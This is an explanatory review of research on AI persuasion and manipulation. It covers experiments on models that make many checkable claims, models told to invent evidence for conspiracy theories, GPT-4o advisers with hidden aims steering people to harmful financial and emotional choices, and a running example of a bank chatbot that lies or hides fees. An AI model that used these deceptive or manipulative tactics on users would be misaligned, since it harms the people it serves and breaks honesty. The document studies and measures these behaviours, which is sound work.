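The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. One told the model to tell stories, another to show that other people agreed, and another to appeal to the participant's moral values. The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, producing 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the participant's views.

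To see why facts worked, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between conditions. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the claims, and the instruction to use evidence probably also changed the tone and length of the replies. The claims are therefore the most likely explanation, but the study doesn't establish that they caused the effect.

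The claims were also less accurate when the models were more persuasive. A fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the model was instructed to give facts and 78% under the other instructions. The developer's later training showed the same pattern, with the share of accurate claims 13 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version than for the older one.

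Inaccuracy is more likely to be a side effect of producing so many claims than the reason the claims persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to give facts, and if anything slightly less so (−0.7 points, which could be chance). This is only weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points. But the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers had taken the total number of claims into account.

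Newer models may make even more checkable claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a later model given the same persuasion instructions made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The paper suggests that the newer model explains the difference, though the comparison was not controlled.

### Expert humans and a slowed-down AI

If AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, it should lose its advantage when it has to write like a human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

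The first three experiments were about ten British political issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. They didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to world champions in debating, and most could win prizes of up to £1,000.

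| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. During coaching, they practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

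The researchers then made the AI's replies shorter and slower. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. The limited AI wrote 55 words on average and waited 92 seconds. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unlimited AI and exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its conversations lasted about as many turns as before, so the unlimited AI's advantage hadn't come just from keeping people talking longer.

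The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by about half as much. But they rated it 7.5 points more human-like. If the AI had persuaded people mainly by seeming human, one would expect the limit to have made it more persuasive.

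Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion and predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

The experiment shows that the limit as a whole made the AI less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues made the replies both shorter and slower, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also doesn't show how the claims persuade people. The researchers offer three possibilities: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is a shortcut of the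 kind the dual-process theories describe. One way to test for it would be to pad the AI's replies with claims that are true but irrelevant. If these worked nearly as well as good ones, people would have to be responding to the number of claims.

A follow-up in September 2026 found that, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The elaboration likelihood model suggests that the AI's effect would have faded faster than the humans' if people had followed the AI mostly by shortcut. Instead, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. But both remaining effects are so small that this is weak evidence about how people had been thinking.

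In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers to persuade participants to give money to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Each participant received a one-pound bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on how much participants donated from a new bonus.

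This result doesn't show that a large volume of facts also works for donations. In the same team's earlier study of petitions, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act. The researchers therefore told the AI to use narrower information about what a donation achieves in practice. They gave it only this instruction, so they can't say how much the instruction contributed to the result.

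The researchers also asked participants what their partner had done, to compare seven possible mechanisms, such as stirring emotions or getting people to plan a donation. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven, but the researchers point out that people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything. Asking people how they were persuaded is therefore not much better than counting techniques in transcripts.

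### Arguing back

The features of a message are only part of a conversation, because the person being persuaded can answer. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with his colleague Jung, in which a language model argued against whatever view participants held on a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but the same kind of model wrote the replies in both cases.

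Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They disagreed openly less often, used "but" and "however" less, and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Arguing back probably protects an opinion because people have to come up with new reasons for it. In pilot studies, people said that an AI was harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Participants may therefore have seen little point in arguing with it.

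Tomaino and Jung tested this explanation by changing the supposed cause. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner, participants argued more and the AI lost some of its advantage. When participants could read a message but not reply, the AI label no longer gave an advantage. These tests are more informative than the first comparison alone because they change a psychological process rather than just a feature of the system. However, they may not isolate that process, since a model that adapts its replies may have said different things to people who argued more.

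The finding complicates El-Sayed and colleagues' account of anthropomorphism, in which human traits make an AI more persuasive. People may trust an AI more when it seems human, but they may also argue with it more. So the bank's chatbot might sell more of fund B by reminding savers that it is only a program.

It also suggests another explanation for the slowed-down AI's 4.2-point loss. Nobody had told those participants what they were talking to, but long, instant replies may have led many to guess. The slowed-down AI seemed more human, so people may have argued with it more, and some of the loss may have come from that rather than from the missing facts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that long, fast messages may leave people less opportunity to argue. An experiment that separately varied reply length, delay and the label could show how much each contributed.

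## Telling rational persuasion from manipulation

A saver's trust in her bank's chatbot makes it easier for the chatbot to explain fund B to her, but also to mislead her. So knowing how it persuaded her doesn't settle whether it did so fairly. A correct comparison of fees is clearly rational persuasion and a lie about past returns is clearly manipulation, but much of a sales conversation can be harder to classify. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for these harder cases, and they classify some ordinary ones differently.

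### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking herself what was affecting her. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants a partner to clean the house pretends that his mother is coming to visit. The partner then makes a sensible decision based on a false belief. The exploited weaknesses may be common biases or personal circumstances, such as money troubles that make someone an easy target for a high-interest loan.

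This criterion separates manipulation from coercion, since a threat works only if the person knows about it. It also distinguishes between nudges. A nutrition label works openly and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level influences people without their noticing, so Susser and colleagues consider it plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified.

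Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that manipulation can be completely open. He borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. The guilt trip is obvious, but she feels terrible and cancels. In another case, a worker competing for a promotion openly tries to get his rival, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again, and keeps offering her drinks until she relapses. Klenk adds a marketing expert who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows why she is getting them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

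Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but not of the worker who made no secret of his plan. Susser and colleagues also argue that someone who knows about an influence can take it into account, but the marketing expert knew about the advertisements and was affected anyway.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be covert, whether it occurs depends on whether the victim notices it. Suppose the chatbot sends the same alarming message to two savers, and only one of them sees through it. By this criterion, it has manipulated only the other saver. Susser and colleagues' distinction between attempted and successful manipulation partly answers this objection, because a researcher could count the attempts. Klenk also worries that if people can stop manipulation by noticing it, governments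 may prefer educating the public to restricting the manipulators.

### Bypassing or countering reason

*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes two kinds of influence that don't work by argument. "Reason-bypassing" influence goes around a person's reasoning, often without her awareness, as defaults and framing do. "Reason-countering" influence works against her reasoning through emotions (such as Janice's guilt), desires or social pressure, and she often knows it is happening.

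Social pressure can influence people whether or not they notice it. Someone who hears that 86% of people wear seat belts may put one on without thinking about why. If a boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers, an employee will feel the pressure and know where it comes from.

El-Sayed and colleagues present these as two kinds of manipulation, but Blumenthal-Barby introduced them partly to avoid that word. She argues that Faden and Beauchamp use it so broadly that a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture counts as a manipulator. She also denies that bypassing reason always threatens autonomy. She thinks this depends on whether the influence blocks any options, whether the person is aware of it, and whether they would object if they knew about it.

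The criterion works best for framing. A doctor who wants a patient to agree to surgery might say that 90% of patients survive rather than that 10% die. Both statements are true and give the same information, so if the patient agrees only when she hears the survival rate, the wording, not the facts, has influenced her.

Lies are harder to classify. If someone falsely tells a saver that investment B has never had a losing year, and she concludes that it is fairly safe, she is reasoning well from a false premise. The lie has not obviously bypassed or countered her reasoning.

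Emotional appeals cause a different problem. Blumenthal-Barby imagines two doctors who show the same patient the same vivid video of what could happen without surgery. One thinks it will help the patient appreciate the consequences, while the other thinks the patient is an idiot who will respond only to fear. Blumenthal-Barby considers the second doctor's conduct wrong if the patient senses this attitude, because it damages their relationship. But a researcher who had only the video couldn't tell which doctor had shown it.

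### Leading someone into a mistake

The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's state of mind. The definition covers both lies and unfair emotional appeals, because the mistake may be a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics of both kinds, including exaggerating an option's advantages and inducing an emotion that makes the option seem more appropriate than it is.

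This account allows for fair emotional appeals. If a criminal is trying to steal a saver's money, fear is the right emotion for the saver to feel, so a message that frightens her is fair. The account also distinguishes between uses of framing. If the doctor talks about survival because the patient overestimates the risk, the wording still bypasses her reasoning, but it makes her view of the operation more accurate.

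It is difficult to decide whose standard determines what counts as a mistake. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's account as "influencer-centered", meaning that the standard is the influencer's own. Janice's father sincerely thinks that she ought to feel guilty, so by his standard he isn't leading her into a mistake, although the guilt trip still looks manipulative. It is unclear whether a chatbot has any such standard. Researchers could instead ask whether the saver's new belief or fear fits the evidence, but they would then count honest errors as manipulation, much as Jones and Bergen's broad use of "deception" includes hallucinations.

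### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines manipulation without requiring it to be covert. On his definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows her the reasons she may have for it. The manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators are often cunning.

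Klenk's definition covers the baby advertisements, because the advertisers presumably cared only about what would sell. It also covers many parents of small children, so he doesn't treat all manipulation as wrong.

Klenk's definition seems to suit a chatbot rewarded only for sales, which would learn to send whatever messages sold fund B, whether or not they helped savers understand it. But if an accurate comparison of fees sold best, the definition appears to make that comparison manipulative, while the same comparison from a chatbot trained to inform savers would be rational persuasion. Researchers would have to examine how developers trained each chatbot, because the transcripts would be identical. They would also have to decide whether a chatbot "aims" at anything.

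The four criteria give different answers for these cases:

| What the chatbot does | Hidden exploitation | Bypasses or counters reason | Introduces a mistake | Indifferent to reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsely says that B has never had a losing year, to make a sale | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Openly makes a saver feel guilty for still preferring A | No | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is unjustified | Yes |
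| Calms a saver who overestimates B's risk by mentioning its eight good years instead of its two bad ones | Probably not, since it corrects an error | Yes | No | Depends on why it chose those words |
| Compares fees accurately, but only because that sells B | No | No | No | Yes |

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is a reasonable compromise for judging transcripts. It counts a message as manipulative if it exploits biases and heuristics or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of her decision-making. The lie and the guilt trip meet this definition. The accurate comparison doesn't, and the calming message probably doesn't either, because it improves her judgement of the risk. Raters don't have to show that a message was covert or intentional, but they still have a lot to decide about what is "likely to damage" autonomy or decision-making.

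### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm done by the way a system influences someone from harm that results from what she then believes or does:

| | Rational persuasion | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process harm | No | Yes, to autonomy or the integrity of a person's thinking |
| Outcome harm | Possible | Possible |

Rational persuasion can end badly because nobody knows everything relevant. In one of their examples, good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child is allergic to an ingredient. In another, an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she develops an eating disorder. At the bank, the chatbot might correctly explain that B is cheaper and usually does better over ten years. If the saver unexpectedly loses her job during a market fall and has to sell, she loses money although nobody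 misled her.

Conversely, the chatbot could lie to a saver about B, and B could then make her rich. A bank that looked only for savers who lost money would miss the lie. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always causes process harm, but causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary widely between people. For example, advice to count calories may help one user and endanger an underweight one. A developer can look for manipulative messages before releasing a system, without knowing who will read them.

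*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, disputes the claim that manipulation always harms autonomy. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers need empirical evidence to show a loss of autonomy. If that is right, the "yes" in the table is too strong, though a lie might still wrong the saver in some other way.

### Fast and slow thinking

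Kong proposes a psychological version of the distinction, based on dual-process theory, in which manipulation relies on fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion on slow, deliberate thinking. Kong also suggests that a language model could label a comment as "rational persuasion" or "manipulation" by first identifying which kind of thinking the comment would engage.

One problem is that fast thinking can be reasonable. A saver who follows the rule "avoid funds with high fees" will choose quickly and often well. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that simple rules based on experience can beat complex analysis when a lot is uncertain. Some honest messages, such as "That email is a scam, so don't click the link," also need a fast response.

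Slow thinking doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose the chatbot gives a saver 15 true facts about B's managers, returns and annual charges, but never mentions the fee for leaving early. She could spend an evening checking every fact and still reach the wrong conclusion, and her careful reading may make her more confident in it.

Kong's criterion also makes the label depend on the reader. Two savers might see the same table of fees, which is equally fair to both, but one studies it for ten minutes while the other glances at it and concludes that the bank must have been thorough.

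The proposal is still plausible as a claim about tendencies, and Kong does call it an assumption. A message that works on a quick impression is likely to meet fewer objections, which helps a persuader with a weak case. A deadline such as "This offer ends at midnight" also gives a saver less time to think. Raters could therefore treat an appeal to fast thinking as a reason to look more closely at a message, without automatically labelling it manipulation.

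Researchers could test the tendency by having raters label messages as rational or manipulative without using the theory, then giving some readers plenty of time and hurrying others. If Kong is right, hurrying readers should weaken the effect of rational messages more than manipulative ones.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

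The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued for. In the third, it had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
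| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by roughly two-thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against one. Part of the reduction came from the model failing to promote the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Where it did promote the conspiracy, its effect was 64% of the standard version's.

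A persuader can mislead people with mostly true claims. In the three studies, belief in the conspiracy rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting it. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. Someone labelling a transcript therefore can't call the conversation rational just because every claim in it is true.

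The participants' own impressions would not have been a good guide. In the first study, they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against (an average of 4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and considered the two sides about equally unbiased. These ratings may be partly because everyone had picked a theory they found somewhat credible, so a model that supported it was agreeing with them.

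The experiment doesn't directly compare rational persuasion with manipulation, because a person can argue for a false theory without manipulating anyone, by sincerely presenting the best evidence available. The models that argued against conspiracies also made false claims, so some participants may have reached a true conclusion through manipulation.

The effect of the accuracy instruction is also less certain than the effect of the side the model took. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to a side within each study, but recruited the participants for each study separately. Participants in the third study were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the first two. The researchers also didn't preregister the third study's analysis.

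In the first study, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned afterwards that the model might have misled them, and another model rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy kept their new view after a correction. Another way to tell manipulation from rational persuasion may therefore be to check whether a change of mind survives once the person learns what was wrong with the arguments. The test isn't clean, because the correcting model was also persuading people.

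The fourth study used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracies by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. A label based only on the model's instructions would have been wrong for most of GPT-5.2's conversations.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

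*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 233 people who consulted a neutral adviser, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a list of tactics. All three advisers ran on GPT-4o. The two with a hidden aim would earn 100 imaginary points for steering someone to a particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one.

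Participants switched to a harmful option at these rates:

| Decisions | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral adviser.)

The list of tactics didn't increase the rate of harmful switches. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people's decisions. But the adviser without the list also had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o didn't need a list of tactics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a hidden aim would be as effective if the adviser argued fairly.

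The agent in Anthropic's trial with the analysts had an undisclosed lean and instructions to argue honestly, and it still influenced them a great deal. To compare honest argument with manipulation directly, researchers would need to give several advisers the same hidden aim and vary only how they could pursue it. Akbulut and colleagues came close to this when they told one version of their model to use specific manipulative techniques, and gave another a covert goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

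Sabour and colleagues' results also bear on whether manipulation has to be covert. Some participants mentioned signs that the adviser had an ulterior motive, although nobody had asked them about one. In the financial group, none did so with the neutral adviser, 13.2% did when the adviser had only a hidden aim, and 28.9% did when it also had the list. The list led more participants to mention such signs without making the adviser noticeably less effective, which fits Klenk's view that people can see an influence and still give in to it. However, these are group averages, so the people who noticed the signs may have been the ones who resisted.

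### Labelling a mixed transcript

El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who explains the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. A single label for the whole conversation would hide either the rational persuasion or the manipulation, so it makes more sense to label its parts.

Suppose the bank wants five people to assess a transcript from its chatbot. They first need a reliable fact sheet about both funds, because they can't recognise a false claim or an omitted fee without one. At this stage, they shouldn't know what the bank told the chatbot to do or whether the saver later lost money, since either could affect their judgement.

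Next, someone splits the transcript into moves. A move is a piece of text that does one thing, such as making a claim, asking a question or paying a compliment. Each rater then answers four questions about every move, without consulting the others:

- Is it false, or true but likely to mislead?
- Does it encourage a feeling or a shortcut that the facts don't support?
- Could the saver easily tell how it was meant to influence her?
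- Would she object if someone explained that to her?

A move is manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes and this makes the move likely to damage her decision-making. The question about awareness lets readers who prefer Susser and colleagues' criterion apply it. The question about objecting comes from Blumenthal-Barby, who points out that the answer can depend on how the move is described. A patient might object to a doctor who "framed the risks to get your consent" but not to one who "chose words that wouldn't frighten you". Raters should therefore agree on a plain description of each kind of move before they start.

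They should also read the conversation as a whole, because no single move contains an omission. Here is an invented result:

| What the chatbot does | Possible problem | Raters who call it manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives both funds' annual charges correctly | None | 0 of 5 |
| Says, truthfully, that most savers of her age choose B | Social pressure | 2 of 5 |
| Tells her that she asks very sharp questions | Flattery | 1 of 5 |
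| Presents one bad month for A as a trend | Fearmongering | 5 of 5 |
| Says that B has never had a losing year, when it has had two | Deception | 5 of 5 |
| Never mentions the fee for leaving B early (whole conversation) | Cherry-picking | 4 of 5 |

The bank should keep these split ratings and ask the raters to explain them. If two raters disagree because one misread the fact sheet, they can correct the mistake. If they disagree about whether other savers' choices are a relevant reason, they are applying the definition differently, and a majority vote would hide that difference.

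With a larger set of moves, the bank can measure agreement, but a simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two raters label 100 moves and each calls 20 of them manipulative, but they agree on only ten of those. They also agree that 70 moves are not manipulative, so they agree on 80% of the moves. If they had labelled moves at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

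κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Costello and colleagues report a kappa of 0.66 between an automated judge and human raters on the narrower question of whether a message attempts to persuade.

Where raters can't agree on a label, the bank can report a range. In the example, two of the five moves are manipulative according to all five raters, and four are according to at least one. The range is therefore 40% to 80%, depending on how strictly one counts. The bank should also list the serious problems separately, because a saver may choose B entirely because of one lie. In this transcript, the serious problems are the false claim about losing years and the failure to mention the exit fee.

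## Measuring persuasion once it is defined

Raters can tell from a transcript what a chatbot did, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers measure the two separately. Propensity is how often a system attempts persuasion or uses manipulative techniques. Efficacy is how much the system changes what people believe or do. Influence means a change that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so measuring efficacy requires a baseline, which is what similar people would have believed or done without the attempt.

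Suppose the bank's chatbot uses fearmongering in 30 of 100 conversations, and 45 of the 100 savers choose fund B. The 30 measures propensity, but the 45 doesn't yet measure efficacy because 45 savers might have chosen B anyway.

Gausen lists five ways to measure AI influence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers can check whether a model refuses to influence people, let it talk to a simulated user, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, analyse chat logs after release, or run a randomised trial with real people. The first two are the most common because developers can repeat them regularly. But they mainly measure the model's behaviour, and the same argument may work on one person and fail on another. Gausen therefore considers randomised trials the "gold standard" for measuring effects on people.

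### Nine studies of one model

The fund experiment by Akbulut and colleagues was part of a larger project that measured propensity and efficacy separately. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but riskier and the other gentler.

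In each domain, about a third of participants read six cards that favoured one side. The others talked to a language model instructed to argue for one side. With "explicit steering", the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques. With "non-explicit steering", it received only the goal.

Akbulut and colleagues used two measures of belief. A belief "flipped" if someone crossed the midpoint of the scale to the favoured side. It was "strengthened" if someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 out of 100 had to reach at least 80. They also used two measures of action, one that cost participants nothing and one that cost them part of a bonus.

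These are the percentages of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts:

| Outcome | Cards | AI with only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preferred fund flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
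| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance. Both versions clearly beat the cards on both belief measures in finance and policy, and got more people to sign petitions and stake their bonus. The differences in donations and requests for a financial adviser could have been due to chance.

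In health, the AI told to manipulate flipped more preferences than the cards did, but the AI given only a goal strengthened fewer than the cards did. Neither AI had a detectable effect on actions. Participants also rated the AI as less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health than in the other domains. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

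Outcomes also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act. These comparisons pooled everyone in a country, including people who had only read cards, so they don't show whether the AI's advantage over the cards differed between countries.

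### Frequent manipulation and successful persuasion

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of those from the AI given only a goal.

The AI told to manipulate used these cues more than three times as often, but it was hardly more persuasive. The two versions did not differ detectably on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three domains, they differed on only three of the 12 outcomes, two of them in health.

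Participants were less likely to move in the AI's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The AI may have used guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt makes people harder to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be chance findings.

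The propensity figures depend on how well the judging model detects the cues. The model's labels matched experts' labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched human raters' labels only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large to result from the judge's errors alone, but the exact figures are less certain.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measures of change "manipulative efficacy". "Persuasive efficacy" would be more accurate, because the measures include people who changed their minds after hearing a fair argument. In the policy studies, more than 90% of responses from the AI given only a goal contained none of the eight cues, yet that AI flipped almost as many beliefs as the AI told to manipulate.

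### The persuasion rate

Akbulut and colleagues report their comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. For the AI with only a goal, the odds ratio was 1.25 both for signing petitions and for donating. But the share of people who signed rose by about five percentage points, while the share who donated rose by 2.5, because far fewer people donated to begin with.

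Economists often use another measure, the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion: Empirical Evidence*, use it to compare studies of consumers, voters, donors and investors. It estimates what percentage of the people who receive a message, and weren't already going to act, change their behaviour because of it:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

- f is the persuasion rate, as a percentage.
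- T is the treatment group, which researchers try to reach with the message, and C is the control group.
- y_T and y_C are the shares of each group that take the action.
- e_T and e_C are the shares of each group that actually receive the message.
- y_0 is the share that would take the action if there were no message at all.

The first fraction adjusts the difference in behaviour for how many people the message reached, and the second for how many were left to convince. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's example, leaflets urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. Suppose only 10% of the treatment group received a leaflet and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50%, even though turnout rose only slightly.

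Researchers usually can't observe y_0, so they use y_C instead. This works if hardly anyone in the control group received the message, or if the message had little effect. In a 1920s study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite, 33% of people registered to vote without a reminder card and 42% registered with one. If everyone in the treatment group received the card, the persuasion rate is (42 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 13%.

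The exposure terms matter for chatbots outside the laboratory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some people a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, the subject had never come up for 40% of them. Assignment to this chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary) and raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the shift by this increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for the people the argument reached.

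Suppose the bank tests its chatbot on two groups of savers, each split into a treatment group and a control group. Everyone in the treatment groups talks to the chatbot, and nobody in the control groups does.

| | Choose B without the chatbot | Choose B with it | Difference | Persuasion rate | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger savers | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 15 / 70 = 21% | 1.9 |
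| Older savers | 80% | 87% | 7 points | 7 / 20 = 35% | 1.7 |

The chatbot has a larger effect on younger savers when measured by the difference or the odds ratio, but on older savers when measured by the persuasion rate. All three measures are valid, but the difference is the best guide to how many savers will move. The persuasion rate better shows how often the chatbot persuades someone who wouldn't otherwise have chosen B. The bank should publish all four percentages so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

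### When the persuasion rate misleads

Jun and Lee (2022), in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*, show that the formula often doesn't give the true persuasion rate, partly because it assumes the message never dissuades anyone.

Suppose 30 of 100 younger savers would choose B without the chatbot. The chatbot might win over 20 of the other 70 but annoy five of the 30 so much that they choose A. Then 45 savers choose B, so the formula gives 15 / 70, or 21%, while the true rate is 20 / 70, or 29%. The bank can't work out the true rate from the totals, because it never sees each saver's choice both with and without the chatbot. It can only conclude that the true rate is at least 21%.

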